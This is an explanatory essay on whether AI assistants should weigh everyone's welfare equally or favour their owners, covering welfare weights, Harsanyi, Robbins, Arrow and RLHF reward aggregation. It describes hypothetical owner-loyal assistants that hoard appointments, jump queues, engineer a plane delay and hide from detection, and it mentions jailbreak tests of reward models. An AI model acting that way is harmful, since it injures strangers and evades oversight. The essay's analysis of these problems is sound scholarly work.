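# Impartial AI assistants, central value judgment and the knowledge problem

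## What the objection says and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, booking, buying, writing and bargaining. Much of this work affects other people, who have no say over the assistant. Whoever designs one has to decide, on purpose or by default, how much those effects should count. An *impartial assistant* has an objective that counts the welfare of everyone its actions affect, with no special weight for its owner. An *owner-weighted assistant* counts its owner's welfare or wishes more than other people's, and in the extreme case counts nothing else. "Owner" here means anyone who uses the assistant as their own, whether or not they paid for it.

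Critics of impartial AI assistants argue that somebody would have to decide how much each person's welfare counts, and that nobody is fit to do so. They take much of this argument from a twentieth-century dispute over economic planning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a version of it in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, writing that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'.

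### One request, two assistants

Suppose Ana is slightly worried about a mole and asks her assistant to book a dermatologist's appointment at a convenient time. Five clinics in her city post cancelled appointments online each morning. All of them let patients book elsewhere as well and cancel a day ahead for free. The assistant can book a slot at every clinic within a second of its appearing. It can hold all five until Ana knows her plans for the week, and cancel each one she doesn't want the evening before, when it is too late for most other patients to use it. Ana then gets her pick of times, while four strangers wait several more weeks to see a doctor.

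An assistant that counted only Ana would take all five slots. This would make her better off and break no law or clinic rule. An impartial assistant would weigh her convenience against the four delays and, unless the delays were trivial, book only one slot. If it could tell that the next patient in line had a mole far more likely to be dangerous, it would book none, and Ana would wait. Strict impartiality requires an assistant to give up its owner's benefit whenever somebody else would gain more, as well as to avoid harming strangers for the owner's sake.

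Economists call the strangers' loss an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses that idea to draw a similar distinction. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the externalities, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. These categories closely but imperfectly match the two kinds of assistant. When two firms compete, each firm's AI system may inflict heavy losses on the other firm, but Korinek and Balwit still count both systems as socially aligned because society's norms permit competition. A strictly impartial assistant would have to give the rival's loss the same weight as anybody else's.

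### The weighted sum

One formula describes both kinds of assistant:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here n is the number of people an action affects, and each U measures how well one of them fares. Each w is a *welfare weight*, which multiplies that person's welfare before it is added to the total, W. The assistant chooses the option with the highest W. This rule is a *social welfare function*, meaning that it ranks outcomes for a group by how each member fares. Such functions need not be sums. Korinek and Balwit also describe one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares.

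To illustrate the weights with invented numbers, suppose that booking five slots instead of one raises Ana's welfare by 3 units and lowers each of the four strangers' welfare by 2. If everyone has a weight of 1, W changes by 3 − 8 = −5, so the assistant books one slot. If Ana has a weight of 1 and the strangers have a weight of 0, W rises by 3, so the assistant books five.

Most possible assistants lie between these two extremes. If each stranger has a weight of 1 and Ana has a weight of k, hoarding changes W by 3k − 8, which is positive when k is greater than 8/3, or about 2.7. An assistant that counts Ana double therefore behaves as an impartial one would here, while one that counts her triple hoards appointments. If hoarding harmed the strangers less, the assistant that counts her double could hoard too. So the label "owner-weighted" covers a wide range of conduct. Forethought's *AI should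 be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for AI systems in this middle range, which work for their users but also consider the interests of wider society when making decisions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the formula's use in AI research to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how the world will go. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for making them equal, but an assistant that counts only its owner's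 preferences also meets the unanimity condition, because whenever everyone prefers an outcome, the owner does too.

### Russell's loyal and altruistic robots

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the contrast for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). His first case is a robot, Robbie, that attends only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. Harriet finds that she has promised to attend both her anniversary dinner and a meeting with a secretary-general on the same evening. Robbie has already arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane.

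Russell doubts that rules would be enough to restrain such a robot. Under strict liability, Harriet or the manufacturer would answer for anything Robbie does, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite. He thinks this would fail because it would only give a loyal robot a reason to avoid detection. Preventing crimes would not be enough either. Robbie would still cut in line at the supermarket whenever it could, and would walk past a man having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. All of this is legal, and Russell expects it to become intolerable on a large scale, with legislatures passing hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes that machines find. Ana's five appointments are one such loophole. Russell thinks people mostly leave these loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they lack the ingenuity to spot the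 gaps.

The position Russell attacks has serious defenders. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes its model from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and argues for training AI agents to be loyal to the person they act for except where that would break the law. It also points out that the company that deploys an assistant has its own interests, which may conflict with the user's. The example of Harriet and Robbie doesn't include this complication.

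How badly a loyal robot behaves depends on its owner. If Harriet is scrupulous, Russell notes, Robbie will never delay the plane, because she would hate it. He models this with a caring factor, a number for how much another person's well-being counts in one's own utility. In the clinic example, if Ana cares about each stranger's welfare at a rate c, the five slots are worth 3 − 8c to her, and an assistant that serves Ana alone will book only one once c exceeds 3/8. An assistant's regard for strangers can come from its owner's preferences or from weights that somebody else built into it, and its conduct may look identical from outside. The dispute is largely over who should set the amount of regard. If the owner is sadistic, a loyal robot would look for ways to hurt people. Russell concludes that loyalty can work only if the robot also considers other people's preferences.

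In Russell's second case, the robot Robbie gives everyone equal weight. Harriet comes home very hungry, having missed lunch, and asks for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell observes that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one and humanity would not benefit. He calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie will need some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society might compensate her for its claim on Robbie's time. He also expects robots to coordinate so that they do not all go to Somalia at once.

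Extra loyalty is a value of k above 1. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that any additional weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. The clinic arithmetic supports this, at least for weights above the threshold. Hanson's larger complaint was that Russell seemed to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If almost everyone had one, Hanson argued, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and cheating would be no worse a problem than it is with clever human servants. That is plausible for theft but less clearly so for the appointments, where Ana's assistant breaks no rule and the other patients' assistants might start holding five slots each.

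### The objection in six premises

People have often asked Russell, more crudely, whose values he means to install in the machine. He answers that he would install nobody's. The machine would learn to predict what each person prefers, if need be with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, reports a further reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell told him that a machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect plural values, because an action that affected only people with communitarian values would reflect those values, and likewise for individualists. Where an action affects both groups and they want different things, trade-offs are unavoidable, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice.

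The careful form of the objection starts from those trade-offs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* states it most fully in the academic literature, and the version below also draws on other writers.

1. Acting on everyone's welfare requires a common scale and a set of weights. The figures of 3 units for Ana and 2 for each stranger were pure stipulation. A real assistant would need some way to measure her convenience and their delays in the same unit, and then a weight for each person.

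2. Facts and logic do not fix the scale or the weights. Two people could know everything about Ana's diary and the strangers' health and still disagree about how much each should count. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into collective ones, looks like the obvious tool, but according to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) it seems unable to settle whose interests have standing, how to measure them or how to aggregate them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that evidence and reason alone are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single moral theory.

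3. So some authority must choose. It could be a company, a legislature or an electorate. It could also be an engineer who leaves a default in place without thinking of it as a moral decision.

4. The authority lacks the knowledge to choose the weights well or to apply them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to allocate an economy's resources is never available whole to a single mind, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates his point. Critics extend this to welfare: only Ana knows how much the mole frightens her, and each stranger alone knows what three more weeks of waiting would cost. *Beyond Preferences* puts the difficulty partly in terms of computation. One system would have to infer everybody's preferences from limited information, coordinate production to suit them and plan under uncertainty, and decentralized decisions can sometimes do such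 work at exponentially lower cost.

5. The authority lacks the right to impose its weights. Even good weights would bind people who never accepted them. The issue here is *legitimacy*, the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the quality of those decisions. Korinek and Balwit describe how good intentions can run into it: an altruist who operates an AI system for society's benefit, but whose picture of society's preferences differs from the real ones, becomes a dictator.

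6. Somebody can capture control of the weights. *Capture* means bending an institution or system to serve a narrow interest instead of the people it was set up to serve. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) lists political capture among the ways in which planning can go wrong, along with the loss of local knowledge. *Beyond Preferences* warns of "a tyranny of creator values", in which the people who build a supposedly benevolent system end up imposing their own way of life on everyone else.

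The conclusion is that AI assistants should serve their owners and leave conflicts between owners to bargaining, markets and law.

Premises 4, 5 and 6 are separate reasons to distrust whoever chooses, and resolving one may not resolve the others. A machine that could identify everyone's needs perfectly would resolve the worry about knowledge but not the worry about rights, while a worldwide vote might do the reverse.

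Some who accept most of the premises draw a weaker conclusion. *Beyond Preferences* favors assistants that mainly serve one person but keep to negotiated norms against harming others, and Zuckerberg allows for legal and safety limits. Both also aim their criticism at a single powerful system acting for all of humanity. The objection works only if its premises also hold for much smaller systems, such as an assistant that books appointments.

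The main reply is that an assistant that serves only its owner does not avoid the problem, because it still uses weights for people's welfare, 1 for the owner's and 0 for everybody else's. Somebody chose those weights, and they are as much a judgment about whose welfare counts as any others would be.

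## Comparing welfare between people and setting the weights

Economists have a good method for measuring how much outcomes matter to one person, but they have trouble putting the measurements for two people, such as Ana and a stranger at the clinic, on the same scale.

### A scale with no zero and no unit

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive numbers from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose Ann prefers X to Y, and Y to Z. We offer her a choice between Y for certain and a lottery that gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise, and raise p until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.6, then Y lies six-tenths of the way from Z to X on her scale. If her choices obey certain axioms of rationality, we can also use the resulting numbers, called her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, to predict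 her choices between other gambles.

The procedure fixes only the relative sizes of the gaps. If Z scores 0 and X scores 10, Y scores 6. If Z scores 32 and X scores 212, Y scores 140, and Ann's predicted choices are the same. The two sets of scores are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. If a utility function u describes a person's choices, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Because a and b are arbitrary, the scale has no natural unit or zero.

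A second person, Ben, rates X at 0, Y at 3 and Z at 4. An assistant that added the raw scores would pick X. But Ben's scale could just as well run from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 28. Multiplying all his scores by a positive number k doesn't change his preferences, but it changes the totals to 10 for X, 6 + 3k for Y and 4k for Z.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 2.5 | Total if k = 7 |
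|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 28 |

X wins if k is below 4/3, Y if it is between 4/3 and 6, and Z if it is above 6. Any of the three can win without a change in anyone's preferences.

Rescaling Ben's utility has the same effect as changing his welfare weight, because w × (kU) equals (wk) × U. So "everyone has a weight of 1" means nothing until somebody has fixed the units. An engineer might set k at 7 because they believe Ben feels things more intensely than his raw scores suggest, which is a claim about his mind, or because they believe Ben matters more than Ann, which is a moral claim. The assistant picks Z either way, because Premise 1 requires a scale and a set of weights, but the calculation uses only the product of the two for each person.

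The missing zero doesn't affect how outcomes rank by total welfare, since adding a constant to all of Ben's scores raises every total equally. It does matter to other rules. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding utilities requires comparable units, while Rawls's rule of ranking outcomes by the worst-off person requires comparable levels. On the raw scores, Rawls's rule picks Y, where the worse-off person has 3. If we add 20 to all of Ben's scores, Ann becomes the worse-off person in every outcome, so the rule picks X.

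Even one person's scale may be less precise than this. Ann might be unable to say whether Y belongs at 5.5 or 6.5. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people cannot trade off some of their values against each other, and suggests intervals as one alternative to single numbers.

### Robbins and the missing evidence

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the best-known argument that no evidence could supply a common unit of welfare. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, he criticized a popular argument for redistribution. Its proponents held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted the first claim, which concerns one person's choices. But the second compares two people, and he thought nothing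 in economics supported that comparison.

Robbins asked how economists could settle a disagreement about people's preferences or satisfaction. If they disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied. Introspection reveals only one's own mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative". He gave the example of a visitor from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that people could call this hateful but could not refute it. He considered the democratic assumption that people in similar circumstances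 are capable of equal satisfaction to be a convention too.

This strongly supports premise 2. Robbins also noted that the theory of exchange never needs the comparison, a point that critics of impartial assistants might like even more. The theory can explain why he buys a loaf for sixpence without comparing his enjoyment of the bread with the baker's enjoyment of the money. Yet he refused to use this to defend market outcomes. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium," he wrote. A market may satisfy demand as fully as possible, given what people start with, and still produce a result that nobody has shown to be good.

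Robbins claimed that comparisons of welfare between people rest on value judgments, not that they are worthless. He was willing to assume equal capacity for satisfaction because it was convenient, and he firmly believed that modern societies run on any other assumption were unstable. But he was indignant at hearing that science had shown him to be his neighbor's equal in this respect. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Even Mises Wire, an outlet for the Austrian school of economics that rejects such comparisons as unscientific, concedes that Robbins didn't dismiss them as meaningless. His claim leaves open whether some of the value judgments behind them are better than others.

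### Normalization and the utility monster

A designer might try to avoid the judgment by using a mechanical rule. *Normalization* puts everyone's scores on a common scale, usually by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ann's scores become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.75 and 1. Y wins with a total of 1.35, against 1 for each of the others. This is equivalent to setting k at 2.5. Several proposals for AI systems use similar rules, which look neutral because nobody has to say who feels more.

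But the rule assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. Suppose Ana wants a slot because it suits her diary, and a stranger with a dangerous mole needs the same slot. The rule scores each person's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1, so they tie. A designer could fix this by measuring each person's range over everything that might happen in a life, from an early death upward, but somebody would then have to decide which possibilities to include.

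That decision matters because options that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose there is another option, W, which Ann rates at 5 and Ben at −8. Both of them prefer Y to W, but including W makes Ben's scale run from −8 to 4. His normalized scores for X, Y and Z become about 0.67, 0.92 and 1, and X now beats Y by 1.67 to 1.52. A person who controlled the list of options could therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's weight.

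Normalization does guard against "utility monsters", which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people sacrificed lose. Maximizing total utility would seem to require sacrificing everyone to them. Ben is a mild example once k passes 6, when the assistant gives him his favorite option and leaves Ann with her worst. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than the best life they know of. This weakens Nozick's example, but a utility monster doesn't need a wonderful life. Maximizing the total could give a miserable creature nearly everything if each extra resource did it more good than it would do anyone else. The caste in Robbins's example would be a monster of this sort if the visitor were right.

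On a scale from 0 to 1, nobody can have a stake larger than 1, which stops the utility monster but also hides real differences in need. A limit on k would be less drastic, and Russell seems to accept one. He told Gardels that if somebody's religion required killing you, your right to life would always win, however deep the belief, and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for a talk, he goes further and proposes giving no weight to preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. These ideas are attractive, and they are moral judgments that can't be derived from measuring utility.

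### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi hoped to derive the utilitarian sum from the axioms of rational choice. His 1955 theorem derives only a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, given rational preferences, shared beliefs and respect for unanimity. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes, with a stronger unanimity condition. Under this condition, a lottery over those outcomes that is at least as good as another for everybody is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Every weight must therefore be positive.

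The formula has to be a sum because expected utility is an average over probabilities. If one lottery is a half-and-half mixture of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs, both for each person and in the overall ranking. The condition about what is good for everybody makes overall value depend only on how the individuals fare. A formula that combines their utilities and still puts every mixture at the right point in between must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant.

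The stronger condition excludes an assistant that counts only its owner, which the weaker one allowed. If Ana liked two options equally and one of them hurt a stranger, such an assistant would be indifferent between them. But an assistant that gave each stranger a weight of one-millionth would still satisfy the stronger condition. Greaves writes the sum without weights, because each person's weight can be built into the scale used to measure their welfare. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that the weights are equal in any meaningful sense, and Greaves accepts this as a fair criticism of Harsanyi.

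Harsanyi had a separate argument for weighting everyone equally. He thought that judging morally means choosing as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Your expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities, and with a fixed population the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. According to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he believed this followed "without any additional ethical postulates".

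That is hard to accept, because the equal chance is itself an ethical postulate, though a natural one. Somebody who thought owners deserved more could imagine a lottery with a two-thirds chance of being the owner and a one-third chance of being the stranger, and the same reasoning would give the owner double weight. The lottery also needs a common unit. A chooser who might turn out to be Ann or Ben has to judge how being Ann with X compares with being Ben with Z, and that judgment is k again. Harsanyi proposed an "extended utility function", a single formula expressing psychological laws that would give anybody's utility from their circumstances and personal makeup. He admitted that very little is known about this function and that people must rely on imperfect estimates. Rawls started from a similar thought experiment but arrived at the rule about the worst-off.

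The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Harsanyi's sum adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose between gambles, and the theorem doesn't show that these track well-being. Ann may rate Y at 6 partly because she dislikes risk, when Y is really only halfway between Z and X in how good it is for her. If k is 1.5, Y beats X by 10.5 to 10 on her gambling scores, but X wins by 10 to 9.5 if Y's real value to her is 5. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was making a vague word precise rather than confusing two quantities. Even if that is right, a designer still has to choose one way of making the word precise, and different choices can lead to different bookings.

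Greaves notes that critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, have also questioned the assumption that an overall ranking should obey expected utility. If two patients with equal need want the same slot, and giving it to either would be equally good, expected utility implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to one of them without a toss, but many people think the toss is fairer.

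### Doing without comparisons

Suppose a designer follows Robbins and bans comparisons of welfare between people. The assistant can then use each person's ranking of the options, but no information about who gains more. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining such rankings can meet all the conditions he set. Sen (1999) lists these conditions in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. The rule should produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, and follow those preferences when they are unanimous. Its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. There should also be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

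Von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers contain more information than rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that they do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result as long as comparisons between people are banned. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, traces this to the free choice of zero and unit on each person's scale. Arrow's condition about pairs requires X and Y to be ranked using only people's scores for those two options. If Ann scores them 10 and 6, a change of unit and zero can turn these scores into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and −5, so they show only that she prefers X to Y.

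An assistant that always followed its owner's ranking would meet every condition except the one against dictators, which may explain some of its appeal. Anyone who refuses to compare people's welfare, but still wants a consistent rule that meets the other conditions, must accept a rule that follows one person's ranking. But the theorem gives no reason to choose the owner, since a rule that always followed someone else's ranking would meet the same conditions.

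Sen avoids the impossibility by allowing comparisons between people again. Judgments about who is better off than whom are enough, even with no measure of how much, and Rawls's rule needs nothing more. Another solution is to drop the condition about pairs. Normalization does this, which is why W could change the result between X and Y. So does the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option a person ranks below it. For Ann and Ben it produces a three-way tie at 2 points each. Baccelli argues that such rules still compare people, but by other means. Normalization compares people's gains as shares of their own full ranges, while the Borda count uses the number of options that lie between one choice and another.

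Baccelli also describes rules that multiply utilities instead of adding them. These rules still satisfy the condition about pairs, and they need no common unit, because doubling Ben's scores doubles every product without changing the ranking. But they need a meaningful zero for each person. If Ann scores the options 11, 7 and 1 and Ben scores them 1, 4 and 5, Y has the highest product however Ben's scores are scaled. If Ben's zero moves so that he scores them 101, 104 and 105, X has the highest product. A designer can also favor Ben by raising his utility to a higher power, so the exponents act as weights.

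The remaining option is to leave some outcomes unranked. Sen recounts that from the 1940s many economists fell back on the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement only if it helps somebody and harms nobody. It cannot rank X, Y and Z, since each move between them hurts Ann or Ben. An assistant that acted only on Pareto improvements could hardly book Ana an appointment, because even one slot makes the next patient wait. It would do nothing, and premise 3 is right that doing nothing also favors some people over others.

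### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's weights stay fixed only if everyone has the same beliefs about how the world will go. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what happens when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 20 units of utility from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the color. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But both would prefer the robot to promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

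No robot with fixed weights would carry out this plan. With roughly equal weights, it would split the cake regardless of the color, and if one person counted more than twice as much as the other, it would give that person all of it. So a robot that serves both people as well as possible, as each of them judges it, has to change its weights as it learns. Critch and Russell proved that it must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot later observed. It must also use each person's own beliefs to judge what serves that person.

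Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event occurs, the weights become 4 to 1. After a second, independent event of the same kind, they are 16 to 1. If the two had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor each time, and the ratio would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi. Critch (2017) had derived the same pattern earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and in his slides Russell credits a 2018 version to himself, Critch and Desai.

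The result is a problem for the view that equal weights settle the matter. If a family's shared assistant followed this rule, it would gradually stop serving whichever member was worst at predicting the traffic, the weather and the news. Each member might have agreed to the rule at first, expecting to predict better than the others. Critch and Russell point out that the rule works only if people stay willing to honor it after their predictions turn out worse.

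But a designer doesn't have to follow the rule, which comes from respecting everyone's beliefs, including mistaken ones. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs don't. An assistant built on that view would use the best available forecast for everyone and keep its weights fixed. Somebody also has to decide whether to defer to people's beliefs, and the mathematics doesn't determine the starting weights in either case.

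### How much precision is needed

People compare one another's welfare all the time, often without difficulty. Harsanyi gives the example of choosing which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, where he would consider who would enjoy it most. He thought economists and philosophers influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons, at least for ordinary goods and the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. A comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim, but he thought few moral or political decisions depended on them. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's deeper argument that it's hard to see how people could understand other minds at all without comparing them with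 their own.

None of this gives an exact value for k, but we may not need one. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen complained that earlier writers had considered only full comparability or no comparability. He later illustrated partial comparability with the emperor Nero. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match everyone's utilities one for one. The formal method is to allow a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it does better under every set of weights in the range.

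Suppose the evidence shows only that k lies between 2 and 5. Y is the best option at every value in that range, so choosing it doesn't require a more precise estimate. Y is still best if Ann's score for it could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5. If k could be anywhere between 1 and 5, the evidence no longer settles whether X or Y is better, but it does rule out Z. In the clinic example, taking all five slots is better only if the delays harm the strangers less than three-eighths as much as assumed. A designer could be wrong by a factor of two about how much the strangers mind waiting and still be right to book one slot.

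Robbins could reply that the range has no scientific basis either. Strictly speaking, he would be right, since a skeptic who doubts every inference to another mind can also doubt the bounds. But that skeptic would also have to doubt that a burned hand hurts somebody else about as much as it would hurt him. Sen's other answer is to compare something besides mental states. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Incomes, resources, what people are able to do, weeks of waiting and the risk of an untreated cancer are easier to observe. Choosing what to compare is also a value judgment, but other people can examine and dispute it.

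### Whether a chosen weight is an arbitrary one

Even if facts and logic don't fix the weights, it doesn't follow that any set of weights is just somebody's preference, as the objection suggests. A town council can't settle by measurement what the speed limit outside a school should be, so it has to choose, and reasonable councils choose differently. But a limit of 200 kilometers an hour would still be a mistake, because it would give far too little weight to children's lives compared with drivers' time.

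The caste member in Robbins's example is the hardest test of this reply. Even if nobody can refute him, there are good reasons to reject his tenfold weight. He offers no evidence of any difference between the castes, the claim favors his own, and he would hardly accept the same claim from a member of another caste. None of these reasons comes from a measurement of satisfaction, but they make rejecting the weight less arbitrary than accepting it.

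Reasons of this kind rule out many answers but don't always leave just one. Even people who agree that everyone should count equally can disagree about what equality requires. Those who trust the raw scores will set k at 1 and choose X, while those who think everyone's range from worst to best should count the same will set k at 2.5 and choose Y. Ann does better under one option and Ben under the other, and each could fairly ask whoever chose to explain why.

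## The weights found in AI systems now in use

A developer can release an assistant without writing down a value for k or a welfare weight for strangers. The assistant will still favor some people's interests over others' because of the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers and the way engineers combined those ratings.

### How ratings become a vote

Most assistants run on language models, programs that first learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust these models, usually with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps.

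1. The model writes two responses to the same request, and a person known as a labeler picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.

2. They train a second program, the reward model, to give every response a score. If two responses differ by d points, the reward model predicts that a fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of labelers will pick the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts 73 percent. Training moves the scores until these predictions fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

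3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

The reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of which labeler compared it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. That does little harm when labelers mostly agree. When they want different things, the scores still have to combine their preferences somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, in which each labeler gives a response one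 point for every response they rank below it.

The response that wins most often on average gets the highest score, because the best fit matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one, and a higher score always predicts a higher win rate. If a response beat the others 70 percent of the time on average but its score predicted only 60 percent, raising the score would improve the fit.

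Suppose ten labelers compare three replies to Ana's request for a dermatologist's appointment: book all five slots, book one, or book none and let her wait. Six rank booking five slots first, then one, then none. The other four rank booking one first, then none, then five.

| Reply | Points from the six | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book five | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Book one | 6 | 8 | 14 |
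| Book none | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The reward model gives one slot the highest score, although six of the ten labelers prefer five. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the rule's general tendency to favor broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrower majority likes best. Critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness.

Small technical decisions can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split opinions with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, because they regard the minority's labels as noise. This step, which an engineer might think of as cleaning the data, changes the voting method from the Borda count to the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The five-slot reply beats each of the others by six to four, so the assistant now learns to hoard appointments.

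Near-copies of a reply can also change the result. Suppose the model also produces a clumsier version of the five-slot reply, which all ten labelers rank just below the original. The original now earns 22 points and beats the one-slot reply, which earns 18, even though no labeler has changed their mind. This could easily happen, because language models write many paraphrases of the same answer. The Borda count is vulnerable to near-copies because it drops Arrow's condition about pairs.

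The six could also win without a copy by pretending to like the one-slot option least. The five-slot option would then score 12, the no-slot option 10 and the one-slot option 8. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

### Who votes, and on what

None of these rules measures how much anyone gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of welfare from reading about the grant and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 3.2 units, but four in five users prefer answers without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

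A better algorithm could not fully fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare if it sees only which response each labeler preferred. The two rankings do agree in some conditions, such as when labelers' disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. Ignoring intensity also has an advantage, because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from controlling the assistant, much as normalization stops a utility monster.

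The strangers waiting for a dermatologist don't vote, so their interests count only as far as the labelers care about them. RLHF therefore involves two sets of weights, the weight each labeler gets and the weight each labeler gives to everyone else. Both depend on whom a developer hires. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) reported that about half of OpenAI's labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because their labor was cheap, and that for GPT-4 OpenAI used labelers who agreed with its researchers' preferences. Mishra wanted developers to publish their voting rules so that outsiders could compare models. The hiring details are three years old, and the labelers may be quite different now.

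Developers also choose what question the labelers answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. Labelers had compared pairs of responses, judging half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 percent of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7 percent, and the combined one in 25.1 percent. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary requests.

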